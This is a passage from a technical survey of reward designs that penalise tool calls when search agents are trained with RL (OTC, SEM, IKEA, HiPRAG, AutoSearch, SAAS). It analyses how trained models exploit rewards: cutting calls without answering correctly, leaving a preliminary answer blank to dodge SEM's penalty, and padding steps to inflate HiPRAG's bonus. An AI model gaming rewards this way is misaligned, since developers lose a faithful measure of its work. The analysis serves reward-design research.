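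A discount by step requires a training algorithm that can assign different advantages to different steps. Standard GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, and *GEM* (2025) describes the incentive created by the discount factor γ as incompatible with GRPO. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each round as a separate training sample, while Moonshot AI trains mainly with REINFORCE.

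*GEM* also contains the clearest case of a discount improving what an agent asks. The agent had to find a number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learned whether the target was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ reduced the number of turns towards 5.6, which only binary search achieves. The agent couldn't save turns any other way, because it couldn't have memorised a random number. But a search agent can often save a search by guessing from memory, which is much easier to learn than writing a better query.

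### What counts as a step

*WebSeer* (2025) multiplies the reward by α^*T*, where *T* is the number of answers the agent submits. This term has the same form as a step discount, but it does not penalise searches.

Counting becomes harder when searches run in parallel. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a later Moonshot model in which a main agent can launch several subagents at once. The team counts critical steps, by analogy with the critical path of a project, the chain of tasks that determines when it finishes:

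critical steps = Σ over stages (steps by the main agent + steps by the slowest subagent).

Suppose the main agent uses one step to launch three subagents, which take 4, 6 and 3 steps. The total is 14 steps, but only 1 + 6 = 7 are critical. A limit on critical steps gives the main agent a reason to split the work, provided that the split shortens the longest branch, while a limit on total steps would not.

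Critical steps measure waiting time, not expense. If the two shorter branches found nothing useful, the count would still be 7, and the developer would still pay for their searches. Bashir and Agrawal's count of search decisions has a similar gap.

The Kimi Team also addressed two failures that a step count alone doesn't prevent. In the first, which they call serial collapse, the main agent did everything itself. They added a reward for launching subagents, but this can cause the second failure, in which the agent launches many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. To prevent that, they also rewarded subtasks that subagents finished. Both extra rewards fade to zero during training, so the final model optimises the outcome alone.

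### Scoring against the fewest calls

A fixed price takes no account of how many searches a question requires. Wang and colleagues try to correct for this in OTC, short for Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization. They compare each correct trajectory with the fewest calls, *n*, in any correct trajectory for the same question. When *n* is at least 1, their formula simplifies to

score = sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*)),

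and the reward is this score times the reward for the answer. If the minimum is one call, a trajectory with one call scores 1, one with two calls scores 0.87 and one with four calls scores 0.59.

The penalty depends only on the ratio of *m* to *n*. Making twice the minimum number of calls always reduces the reward by 13%. One extra call therefore reduces it by 13% when the minimum is one but by only 5% when the minimum is two, so an extra call is penalised less on multi-hop questions. OTC is still a uniform penalty because it applies the same rule to every question and doesn't test whether the model needed to search.

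When the minimum is zero, the score changes to cos(*m*π / (2*m* + 4)), where 4 is the call limit in the search experiments. One call then scores 0.87, two score 0.71 and four score 0.50. A single lucky guess without searching therefore cuts the reward for every correct trajectory that searched. Wang and colleagues carry the minimum over from one pass through the data to the next and update it only downwards, so the guess continues to reduce rewards in later passes. *CARE-PO* (2026) objects that the minimum drifts as the model changes, so it isn't a fixed standard of efficiency. The PPO version of OTC samples only one trajectory per question at a time, so it has no minimum to compare with and always uses the cosine formula.

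Two later methods keep the comparison but calculate the penalty differently. *LightSearcher* (2025) uses an exponential decay for calls above the recorded minimum. *SlimSearcher* (2026) gives each type of tool its own weight and compares each trajectory's weighted total with the lowest in the batch, again for correct answers only.

### When one search pays

Whether a penalty discourages a useful search depends on how much the search improves the model's chance of being right. Let *p*₀ be that chance without the search and *p*₁ the chance with it. With an ungated charge, answering immediately earns *p*₀ on average and searching first earns *p*₁ − *c*, so the search pays if

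*p*₁ − *p*₀ > *c*.

With a gated factor, searching earns *p*₁(1 − *c*), so the search pays if

*p*₁(1 − *c*) > *p*₀, or equivalently *p*₁ − *p*₀ > *cp*₁.

The gated threshold is lower because a trajectory pays only when its answer is right. On hard questions, where *p*₁ is small, the difference is large. With *c* = 0.1:

| Accuracy without and with the search | Ungated: reward for searching | Gated: reward for searching |
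|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.05, so skip it | 0.135, so search |
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.60, so search | 0.63, so search |
| 0.85 and 0.93 | 0.83, so skip it | 0.837, so skip it |

In the first row, searching makes a correct answer 1.5 times as likely, yet the ungated penalty still discourages it. In the last row, both rules discourage a search that would raise accuracy by eight points. Gating protects searches on questions the model usually gets wrong, but it can still reduce accuracy.

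The step discount gives the gated rule with γ in place of 1 − *c*, because waiting one more step before answering multiplies the reward by γ. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) state this rule in *Calibrate-Then-Act* as retrieving if *p*₁γ is at least *p*₀.

The ungated rule is much older than language models. *Web-Based Question Answering* (2012) applies it to a system called AskMSR, choosing the number of queries that maximises the expected value of the answer minus a penalty for each query. Users can set how many queries a correct answer is worth. It is sensible to choose *c* the same way. A penalty of 0.1 means that one more correct answer is worth ten searches, so a developer who thinks it is worth 50 would set *c* to 0.02.

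The same reasoning applies to tools that use different amounts of resources, such as a search and a slower page reader. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which one tool has a value of 0.8 and uses 4 units, while another has a value of 0.5 and uses 1. With a penalty of 0.3 per unit, the first has a net value of −0.4 and the second +0.2, so the agent should use only the second tool, even though it is less useful before the penalty.

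For multi-hop questions, the comparison has to cover the whole chain of searches, because the first search may add nothing until the second has run. On MuSiQue, Jin and colleagues report a score of 0.196 for Search-R1, against 0.031 closed-book. With two searches and an ungated penalty of 0.1 per search, the 0.196 falls to −0.004, so never searching scores higher. A gated factor leaves 0.157, well above the closed-book score. On TriviaQA, one search leaves 0.538 even with the ungated penalty, against 0.408 closed-book. The two scores on each set come from different models, so these figures are only illustrations. In them, the ungated penalty suppresses searching on MuSiQue, where the closed-book score is much lower.

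Even a well-chosen penalty helps only if the model can estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁. Ding and colleagues tested this on PopQA with Qwen3-8B, allowing at most one retrieval, which reduced the reward by between 35% and 90%. Never retrieving earned an average reward of 0.226, always retrieving earned 0.213, and letting the model decide earned 0.283. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.618 on average. Correcting the estimates using separate data reduced this gap to 0.029, and giving the corrected estimates to the model raised the average reward to 0.293.

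That experiment used only prompts and did not train the model on the reward. Ding and colleagues did train an agent with reinforcement learning, on a coding task with discounted rewards. The agent learned to run a test before every first attempt at the code, however much testing reduced the reward, even though its prompt gave the size of every reduction.

### What GRPO does to a small penalty

A developer who worries about these thresholds might choose a penalty so small that it matters only between otherwise equal trajectories. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises its success rate and uses length only to break ties. But the proof concerns the average reward, whereas GRPO trains on advantages divided by each group's standard deviation.

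Suppose all four trajectories in a group are correct, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches:

| Searches | Reward, charge of 0.01 | Reward, charge of 0.1 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.8 | −1.41 |

The rewards differ from their mean by *c*, 0, 0 and −*c*, and their standard deviation is *c*/√2. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels *c*, so the trajectory without a search gets an advantage of +1.41 at either value of *c*. This is larger than the +1 for a correct answer in a group with two right and two wrong. In a group whose rewards differ only by the penalty, the training signal is therefore as strong as any, although *SlimSearcher* criticises fixed linear penalties for often giving weak signals.

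*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for any small bonus in a group whose answers all earn the same score. It also points out that the size of the update depends on clipping and other terms as well as the advantages. But *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the effect in an experiment that varied the weight of a small reward for predictions over a tenfold range. Training collapsed in every run, and the size of the advantages showed no trend with the weight.

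In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the penalty per search does matter. For the four fragrance trajectories, a gated factor with *c* = 0.1 gives advantages of +1.13 and +0.86 for the correct answers and −1.00 for both wrong ones. Correctness has the larger effect, and the penalty only separates the two correct trajectories, A and B.

The overall effect depends on how often each kind of group occurs. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 80% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after one search, and currently searches in half its attempts. With a gated factor of 0.99, searching still earns a higher expected reward (0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, against 0.8). However, 52% of groups of four contain only correct answers, and in those groups the advantages depend entirely on which trajectories searched. Averaged over all possible groups, the push away from searching is about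 five times as strong as the push towards it. Training would therefore teach the model to skip the search, even though it adds ten percentage points of accuracy and the penalty is only 1%.

Larger groups reduce the problem. With 16 trajectories per group, only 7% of groups are all correct, and the push towards searching is almost twice as strong as the push away from it. Developers should record the share of all-correct groups during training, because it usually rises as the model improves, and the penalty's influence rises with it.

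Gating matters most when every trajectory in a group is wrong. If four wrong trajectories make 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, an ungated penalty again produces advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the update reinforces the trajectory that never searched. If the model answers a question correctly in only 10% of its attempts, about 66% of groups of four are all wrong. An ungated penalty then mostly teaches the model to search less on such questions. A gated penalty gives all four trajectories a reward of 0, so they have no effect on the update.

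Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. With the smaller penalty, the advantages in the all-correct group above are then +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, so a small penalty has only a small effect. In the example with 80% and 90% accuracy, the updates favour searching on average, whatever the group size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) uses undivided advantages throughout and notes that with only two trajectories, division preserves only the sign of the difference in reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that division also makes updates noisier on questions where rewards barely vary.

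Removing the division by the standard deviation also has drawbacks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division helps training by acting as an adaptive step size. *GDPO* (2026) tested the removal on a 1.5B tool-calling model with separate rewards for correctness and format. Average accuracy barely changed, from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76.3% to 0%. The paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately, scored best on both measures, with 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% of outputs in the correct format. Normalising a search penalty this way would remove its scale in every group, so a developer would have to apply the penalty's weight after normalisation.

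### Training runs that stopped searching

Several experiments with uniform penalties failed. In *PiCA* (2026), a run rewarded for its F1 score and penalised for each search step improved faster than a run rewarded for F1 alone, then collapsed after step 100. A fixed penalty led to a similar collapse around step 250 in Tang and colleagues' experiments. An early gain in efficiency is therefore poor evidence that a penalty is safe.

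*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) suggests that timing is part of the cause. Early in training, the model searches poorly, so many of its searches are penalised without improving the answer. A strong penalty at that stage can teach it to avoid the tool before it has learned how the tool helps. This would affect multi-hop questions most, because the first search rarely leads to a correct answer until the model has learned to write the second.

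A reward that scores zero calls too highly can also teach a model to avoid tools. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a scientific model that works with images through tools. The model's first reward gave a perfect tool score to trajectories with no calls, and the model learned never to call a tool. The developers then gave zero calls a score of 0, one call the full score and further calls less, and added a bonus for using a tool at all. The new reward stopped the avoidance, but a search agent needs a different solution because it should answer some questions from memory.

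### OTC compared with Search-R1

OTC is the most thoroughly tested penalty of this kind for search. Wang and colleagues trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 base models on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, using both PPO and GRPO, and compared them with their reproductions of Search-R1. The averages in the table are calculated from their results on each of the seven usual test sets.

| Model | Exact match, Search-R1 | Exact match, OTC | Searches, Search-R1 | Searches, OTC |
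|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.292 | 0.274 | 1.72 | 1.02 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.313 | 0.370 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.383 | 0.398 | 3.68 | 1.47 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.343 | 0.361 | 2.04 | 0.87 |

In three of the four comparisons, OTC made fewer searches and got more answers right. The largest reduction in searches on any set was about 75%, for the 7B GRPO model on TriviaQA. Searches per question fell from 1.70 to 0.43, while exact match rose slightly, from 0.578 to 0.597.

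The exception is the 3B model trained with PPO. Its accuracy fell on six of the seven sets and stayed the same on Bamboogle. It averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches on every set, including MuSiQue, where each question needs at least two. The model had learned to search about once regardless of the question, so a good part of the reduction came from skipping searches it needed.

Something similar may have happened to the 7B model trained with GRPO. On the three single-hop sets, it did about as well as the 7B PPO model with fewer searches. On the four multi-hop sets, it averaged about one search, compared with almost two for the PPO model, and scored lower on every set: 0.366 against 0.383 on HotpotQA, 0.311 against 0.363 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.130 against 0.152 on MuSiQue and 0.250 against 0.391 on Bamboogle. Lucky guesses that set the minimum to zero could explain this, but so could the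 different algorithm.

The baselines make OTC look better than it probably is. The 7B PPO reproduction of Search-R1 made 3.68 searches per question and scored 0.383, whereas Jin and colleagues reported 0.431 for their 7B agent. Xu and colleagues' PPO agent made only 1.97 searches with an answer-only reward. Much of the reduction in searches may therefore come from starting with a model that searched unusually often. Wang and colleagues observed that GRPO training was unstable and that OTC delayed its collapse, which could account for some of the gain in accuracy. The Search-R1 results for GRPO on Bamboogle also show the same accuracy and number of searches for the 3B and 7B models, which looks like a copying error.

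The comparison changes the prompt as well as the reward. Wang and colleagues told their model to "make every search call count", which the Search-R1 prompt did not do. Xie and colleagues showed that adding one sentence to a prompt can make a model more efficient without any training, so OTC needed a comparison with the new prompt and the old reward.

The average also hides changes on individual questions. On NQ, the 7B PPO model answered 6.5% of questions correctly that its Search-R1 counterpart got wrong, and the reverse was true of 6.9%. Their outcomes therefore differed on about 13% of questions, even though their overall accuracy was nearly the same.

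Wang and colleagues also tried adding the tool score to the answer reward instead of multiplying the two. They found that the model then raised its reward by making fewer calls, without answering correctly. They give no figures, but the result fits the break-even rule. With the cosine score, a trajectory with no searches gets 1 for efficiency even if its answer is wrong, and one with two searches gets 0.71. Two searches would have to raise accuracy by 29 points to offset the lower efficiency score, far more than the 16.5-point gap on MuSiQue.

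Multiplication closes this loophole only if a wrong answer earns nothing. If the developer also rewards correct formatting, a wrong but well-formatted answer earns a positive reward, which in the PPO version increases as the number of searches falls. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because a wrong answer should at least use few searches. But it reopens the loophole, and under GRPO even a small format reward would be enough to rank a group of wrong answers by their number of searches.

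The OTC paper also gives a theoretical argument that the method preserves accuracy, concluding that the best policy answers every question correctly. No agent in these experiments comes close to that. If a model is right 85% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a search, its expected reward under the cosine score is 0.85 for answering from memory and about 0.82 (0.95 × 0.87) for searching, so the reward favours the less accurate choice.

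There is little evidence from tools other than search. Wang and colleagues ran OTC on competition mathematics with a code interpreter, and *AdaTIR* (2026) criticises OTC for a 14.2% drop in accuracy there. That is a relative drop, from 23.3% to 20.0% on a contest with 30 problems, which is a difference of one problem.

In a case study with the 7B models, two agents trained with OTC saved searches in different ways. All the agents answered the question correctly. Search-R1 ran several redundant searches with uninformative queries. The PPO version of OTC wrote a more precise and informative query and needed fewer searches. The GRPO version answered from memory. Wang and colleagues present both as successes, which they were on this question, but only the PPO version showed any improvement in query writing. The reward gives the answer from memory a higher score. A single example does not show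 how often each kind of saving occurred.

### Contextual AI's logarithmic penalty

Bashir and Agrawal use a gated penalty that grows more slowly as searches accumulate. For a correct answer with *m* tool calls, the reward is

max(0, 1 − ε ln(1 + *m*)),

and wrong answers score 0. With their setting of ε = 0.15, the first call costs 0.10, the second 0.06 and the third 0.04. The idea is that the agent should think twice before starting to search, but should keep going once a question has proved hard.

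They chose this logarithmic factor over two alternatives. They rejected an additive bonus that shrinks with the number of calls because it rewards quick wrong answers. They rejected a linear factor, 1 − ε*m*, because it reaches zero after too few calls. At ε = 0.25, a correct answer with five calls would score −0.25, which is worse than a wrong answer, whereas the logarithmic factor stays positive up to 53 calls. If their GRPO implementation divides by the standard deviation, though, ε has no effect in groups where every answer is correct, and only the shape of the curve matters.

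The results are the company's own claims about its product research. On five sets of one-hop and multi-hop questions, an agent trained with the penalty made 1.6 search decisions per question, compared with 1.9 for an agent trained on the answer alone, and Bashir and Agrawal report no loss of accuracy. The number of calls rose steadily during training without the penalty but stayed flat with it. Some of the difference could come from the agent putting more queries into each call, which their count would miss.

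Bashir and Agrawal's best agent was trained to imitate a larger model for 50 steps, then trained with the penalty for 30. This order avoids penalising searches before the model has learned how to search. The agent answered 50.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, against about 46.5% for the agents trained by reinforcement learning alone. Bashir and Agrawal credit most of that improvement to the imitation stage. The penalty's savings were clearest on one- and two-hop questions like those in the training data.

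## Penalising only searches the model did not need

A uniform penalty reduces the reward for a useful search as much as for a wasted one. Several training methods try to avoid this by first estimating whether the model needed the search. They differ mainly in how they make the estimate:

| Method | How it estimates need | What it does to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| SEM | The model answers before it searches | A search after a correct first answer earns 0 |
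| IKEA | Attempts at the same question with more and fewer searches compete | Correct answers earn more with fewer searches |
| HiPRAG | The model answers each query without search results | Correct trajectories earn a bonus for the share of sound steps |
| AutoSearch | The model gives a trial answer after each retrieval | Searches after the first correct trial answer lose reward |
| SAAS | The model attempts each question with and without search | The penalty depends on which attempts succeed |

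### Answering before searching

Sha, Cui and Wang (2025), in *SEM*, have the model write a preliminary answer, *a*₁, before any search. If *a*₁ is good enough, the model should stop. Otherwise it should search and write a second answer, *a*₂. With τ as the F1 score that counts as good enough, the reward is

- F1(*a*₁) if F1(*a*₁) ≥ τ and the model did not search,
- F1(*a*₂) if F1(*a*₁) < τ and the model searched,
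- 0 in all other cases, including badly formatted output.

An unneeded search therefore costs the whole reward. A correct answer followed by a search scores the same as a wrong answer.

A model can avoid this penalty by always leaving its first answer blank and then searching. Suppose it gets a type of question right 40% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after a search, and searching never spoils a correct answer. Guessing and stopping earns 0.40 on average. Guessing and then searching earns 0.30, because the attempts with a correct guess score 0. Leaving the first answer blank and searching earns 0.70. In one of the paper's examples, about the city that hosted an ice hockey draft, the trained model leaves its first answer empty. It may well not have known the city, but the reward would have been the same if it had.

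Half the training data came from MuSiQue and half from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that the model can mostly answer from memory. After training, the 7B model searched on about 97% of MuSiQue and HotpotQA questions, but on only 1.8% of MMLU questions. Sha and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can tell when it needs to search, but a model that had only learned to recognise exam questions would produce much the same figures. Before training, the same model answered 18% of HotpotQA questions correctly from memory in Jin and colleagues' tests. If it could still answer those questions after training, it searched on at least 86% of them.

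The comparison with other methods is also weak. The main baseline, trained on the same data, became unstable, and its 7B version almost never searched. At 14B on HotpotQA, SEM beat a prompted retrieval baseline on exact match (40.4% against 35.1%), but the retrieval baseline scored slightly higher when a model judged the answers (59.6% against 58.4%).

Other methods train on the model's confidence instead of a preliminary answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes FrugalRAG as using GRPO to teach an explicit stop action that balances further queries against confidence. β-GRPO rewards searches that the model makes with high confidence. Wu and colleagues object that confidence thresholds are imperfect proxies and can lead to wrong decisions about when to search. Ding and colleagues' result supports this objection, since their model's stated confidence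 was far from its actual accuracy.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

IKEA, which Ziyang Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no preliminary answer. Lin and colleagues give its reward for search behaviour as

- *k*₊(1 − *m*/*M*) if the answer is correct,
- 0 if the answer is wrong and the model did not search,
- *k*₋ if the answer is wrong and the model did search,

where *m* is the number of searches, *M* is the maximum, and *k*₊ and *k*₋ are constants. The formula makes sense only if *k*₋ is a small positive number, because otherwise a failed search would score no better than a failed guess.

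With *M* = 4 and the illustrative values *k*₊ = 0.5 and *k*₋ = 0.1, the four attempts at the fragrance question receive rewards of 0.25 for A, 0.125 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D. IKEA therefore ranks D above C, the reverse of their order under an ungated penalty.

IKEA's formula applies a gated linear penalty to correct answers, without testing what the model knows. GRPO estimates whether a search was needed by comparing attempts within a group. If some attempts succeed without searching, they get the highest advantages, but if only the attempts that searched succeed, training reinforces searching. A lucky guess can therefore still push the model away from a search it usually needs. Unlike OTC, IKEA doesn't store the minimum number of searches, so the guess doesn't affect how later passes are rewarded.

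The constant *k*₋ also rewards useless searches. If all four answers are wrong and only one trajectory searched, that trajectory gets an advantage of +1.73 regardless of its query. This keeps the model searching on hard questions but does not improve the quality of its queries.

According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, IKEA also depends on a balanced mix of training questions that the model can answer from memory and questions that require a search. IKEA's prompt also favours answering from memory. When *AdaSearch* (2025) used IKEA as a baseline, the prompt told the model to make every search call count, so the reward was not the only pressure to search less.

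### Checking each search against memory

HiPRAG applies the two checks described earlier to every step. It flags any search whose query the model can answer from memory, and any non-search step containing an error. To make these checks possible, Wu and colleagues require the model to write its reasoning as separate, labelled steps, each with its own conclusion.

A correct, well-formatted trajectory earns

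1 + 0.4 × (steps without a flag / all steps).

A wrong answer earns 0.2 if the format is right, however many searches the model ran. On the fragrance question, trajectory A earns 1.4. Trajectory B earns 1.27 if the model can answer the third query from memory.

Because the bonus depends on the share of steps that pass, extra steps can raise it. If B added three easy, correct statements from memory, five of its six steps would pass and its reward would rise to 1.33. Another search for something the model does not know would also raise the reward, even if the answer did not depend on the result.

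Wu and colleagues trained 3B models with each half of the check removed. Accuracy here means that the output contains the reference answer, averaged over all the test questions:

| Reward (3B model, PPO) | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search check only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search check only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
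| Both checks | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

The under-search check alone produced 4.0 of the 4.8 points gained. The over-search check alone, which penalises unneeded searches, slightly reduced accuracy, even though it was far more selective than a uniform penalty. Adding it to the under-search check raised the under-search rate from 16.9% to 38.1%. A developer who worries most about missing searches might reasonably use only the under-search check.

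The 7B model trained with the bonus had an over-search rate of 2.3%, about three points lower than the 5.2% of the same model trained without it. The paper's headline figure is a fall from more than 27% to 2.3%, which uses earlier models as the baseline.

The checks are fairly quick, taking 13% of training time in a profiled 3B run. A manual review of 200 trajectories agreed with the over-search judge 98.3% of the time and with the under-search judge 95.6% of the time. Replacing both judges with open 4B models reduced the trained agent's accuracy only from 64.1% to 63.4%. These results show that the judges apply the definitions reliably, but they don't test whether the definitions correctly identify when the model needs to search.

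### Asking for an answer after each retrieval

A search can be unnecessary for a reason that HiPRAG's check misses: the model may already have found enough. Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSearch*, test for this by asking the model for a trial answer after each retrieval during training. Let *t*\* be the number of searches before the first trial answer that exactly matches the reference. Each search then earns, to a close approximation,

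- 0.4/*t*\* − 0.05 up to and including search *t*\*,
- −0.1 after search *t*\*,
- 0.025 if no trial answer is ever correct.

The searches up to *t*\* earn 0.4 − 0.05*t*\* in total, which is 0.35 if the model finds the answer with one search and 0.30 if it takes two. If the trial answer on the fragrance question first becomes correct after the second search, trajectory A earns 0.30 and B earns 0.20. These amounts are modest compared with the further 1 earned for a correct final answer. Two other terms penalise badly formatted or repeated searches and reward each search that improves the trial answer's F1 score.

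Sun and colleagues compared a 7B model trained this way with Search-R1 on six of the seven usual test sets, leaving out MuSiQue. AutoSearch scored 48.0% on exact match with 1.27 searches per question, while the stronger of two Search-R1 models scored 46.8% with 2.36. An ablation at 3B isolates the effect of the efficiency term better. Adding the term raised the score from 43.3% to 44.3% and cut searches per question from 3.28 to 1.36. However, the model without the term searched about twice as often as either 3B Search-R1 model, probably because the reward for improving trial answers encouraged extra searches, so part of the reduction only offset a side effect of that reward.

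AutoSearch does not test whether the model can answer before the first retrieval, so it can teach a model when to stop searching but not whether to search at all. The 7B model averaged between 1.04 and 1.09 searches on the three single-hop sets, which is consistent with one search on nearly every question. Sun and colleagues report over-search ratios below 2% on those sets, but they count only questions that the model could have answered before its *final* search. A single search on a question the model could already answer therefore adds almost nothing to that ratio.

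They also forced untrained models to run a fixed number of searches. With a 14B model, one search was nearly enough on Natural Questions, while accuracy on Bamboogle peaked at three searches and then fell. The best number on Bamboogle also varied with model size, though not in a simple way, and the 7B model peaked at two. Bamboogle is so small that the exact peaks could be noise, but the broader finding that the right number depends on both the question and the model is more secure.

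### Attempts with and without search

SAAS uses the most direct test of whether to start searching. Tang and colleagues developed it after two training runs with simpler rewards. Under an answer-only reward, almost every trajectory included a search by step 50, and the share of redundant searches rose towards half. The model had learned to search by default and often kept searching after it had enough evidence.

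The second run was the fixed-penalty run described earlier, which collapsed around step 250. Searches dropped sharply, and accuracy was lower than with the answer-only reward. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model skipping searches it needed. They do not report the size of the penalty or whether it was gated, so the run does not show that every fixed penalty would fail.

SAAS replaces the fixed penalty with one that depends on the question. It uses the labels described earlier, based on four attempts by the current model with search disabled and four with search enabled:

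| Category | Condition | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two correct answers without search | −0.05 for every search |
| Search needed | No correct answers without search, at least one with it | −0.05 for each search above the minimum |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None |

The minimum is the fewest searches in any correct search-enabled attempt. The basic reward is the F1 score of the answer, and the penalty applies only if that score is 1.

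Suppose the model never names McComb without searching but does so in three search-enabled attempts, with two, two and three searches. The question falls in the "search needed" category, the minimum is two, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0.95. The penalty applies only to the third search in the last attempt. OTC also uses a minimum, but a lucky guess is less likely to distort the minimum here, because one correct answer in the attempts without search moves the question out of this category. A lucky guess can still distort it if the model answers correctly without searching in a search-enabled attempt.

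Normalisation makes the penalty stronger than it looks. Tang and colleagues compute advantages separately for the two sets of four attempts. If all four search-enabled answers are correct, the size of the penalty cancels out, as it does with a uniform penalty. But SAAS usually applies this pressure only to questions the model has shown it can answer without the extra searches.

### What SAAS saved and what it lost

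Tang and colleagues trained on NQ and HotpotQA, tested on all seven of the usual datasets, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. One of their baselines, StepSearch, rewards each step for new information and penalises redundancy.

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 23.1% | 0 | 29.1% | 0 |
| Rejection sampling | 40.6% | 1.63 | 45.7% | 1.56 |
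| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| StepSearch | 38.7% | 1.69 | 47.6% | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 46.5% | 2.26 | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

SAAS made the fewest searches of any trained model at both sizes. At 7B, HiPRAG was more accurate but made more than twice as many searches. Most of its lead came from NQ, where it scored 56.0% compared with 47.8% for SAAS.

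The answer-only GRPO run is the fairest comparison, because it comes from the same research group and leaves out the search penalty. This run, reported only in the paper's appendix, was more accurate than SAAS on both models in the table and on a third, Qwen3-4B (53.6% against 52.8%). The paper's claim that SAAS does not compromise accuracy is therefore slightly too strong. SAAS still gives up very little accuracy for the searches it saves. At 7B, the answer-only model used about 130 extra searches for each additional correct answer, compared with about 15 in the OTC example from Natural Questions.

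The results for each test set show where the 7B model lost accuracy:

| Test set | Untrained, no search | Answer-only: accuracy (searches) | SAAS: accuracy (searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.7% | 73.9% (2.26) | 74.0% (0.56) |
| NQ | 28.2% | 48.3% (2.32) | 47.8% (0.74) |
| PopQA | 16.9% | 48.0% (2.40) | 47.4% (1.01) |
| HotpotQA | 28.3% | 57.6% (3.02) | 53.6% (0.96) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.7% | 49.2% (3.86) | 45.9% (1.18) |
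| MuSiQue | 8.8% | 25.3% (3.63) | 22.6% (1.30) |
| Bamboogle | 40.0% | 48.8% (3.10) | 49.6% (1.02) |

On the three single-hop sets, SAAS made 1.4 to 1.7 fewer searches per question and lost almost no accuracy. It searched least on TriviaQA, where the untrained model had the most relevant knowledge, and most on PopQA, where the untrained model had the least. Neither set was in the training data. This is the best evidence from any of these methods that a model has learned something about the limits of its own knowledge.

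The multi-hop results are less encouraging, with accuracy falling by 2.7 to 4.0 points on the three large sets. On MuSiQue, the model averaged 1.30 searches, although each question has at least two hops and the untrained model could answer fewer than 9% from memory. Some of the reduction in searches must have come from skipping ones the model needed.

After training, the 7B model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, down from 100% with the answer-only reward. Tang and colleagues do not report an under-search rate or the accuracy on questions the model chose to answer without searching. Both figures are needed to show how much of the remaining difference is search avoidance.

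### Waiting until the model can search

SAAS first trains the model on answer quality alone, then adds the penalty when performance on held-out questions stops improving. In the 3B run, searches rose to about two per question during the first stage, then dropped below one after the penalty began. The F1 score dipped slightly and then stabilised.

When Tang and colleagues removed the first stage, average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, while searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95. This result fits the argument in *Learning When Not to Act* against a strong early penalty. SAAS already gates its penalty, so gating alone evidently did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

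HiPRAG has no separate first stage. It gives its bonus only to correct, well-formatted trajectories, so the bonus has little effect until the model produces some. It also flags errors made without searching, which discourages the model from skipping searches. A penalty without this check probably needs a delayed start more than HiPRAG does.

Two other ablations tested the labels. Labels made once from the untrained model gave 42.8% accuracy with 1.07 searches, so updating them during training appears to help. Requiring only one correct answer without search, instead of two, gave 43.1% with 1.05 searches, as expected, since this rule penalises searching on more questions.

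With stricter thresholds of three and four correct answers, accuracy fell to 43.7% and 43.0%. This is surprising because they leave more questions without a penalty, which should have moved accuracy towards the 46.5% of the answer-only run. Tang and colleagues suggest that the higher thresholds produce noisier labels. Ordinary variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation. If runs vary by two or three points, only the effect of delaying the penalty is clearly larger than that variation.

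### Why HiPRAG scores 100% on the question-level ratio

Part of the gap between HiPRAG's own over-search rate of 2.3% and its 100% in the SAAS evaluation comes from the different denominators. The first figure is a share of searches, and the second is a share of the questions the model could have answered from memory. Suppose a model can answer ten of 100 questions from memory and runs two searches on every question. If HiPRAG's check flags ten of those 200 searches, the over-search rate is 10/200, or 5%, while the question-level ratio is 10/10, or 100%.

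That cannot explain everything, because on single-hop questions the search query is usually for the same fact as the question. On TriviaQA, HiPRAG's 3B model averaged 1.01 searches per question and had an over-search rate of 11.0%. According to Tang and colleagues, the untrained 3B model answers 44.9% of TriviaQA correctly without search. If the trained model searched once on nearly every question, roughly 45% of its searches should have been for facts it could give without searching, about four times the reported rate.

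HiPRAG's check is probably too narrow. It gives the model only the search query, and a string of keywords such as "Curious fragrance information" has no definite answer. It also requires the model's reply to mean the same as the conclusion drawn from the search, so a reply with the right fact and a different detail may not count as a match. The check can therefore miss much of what the model knows even when the judges compare the two texts accurately.

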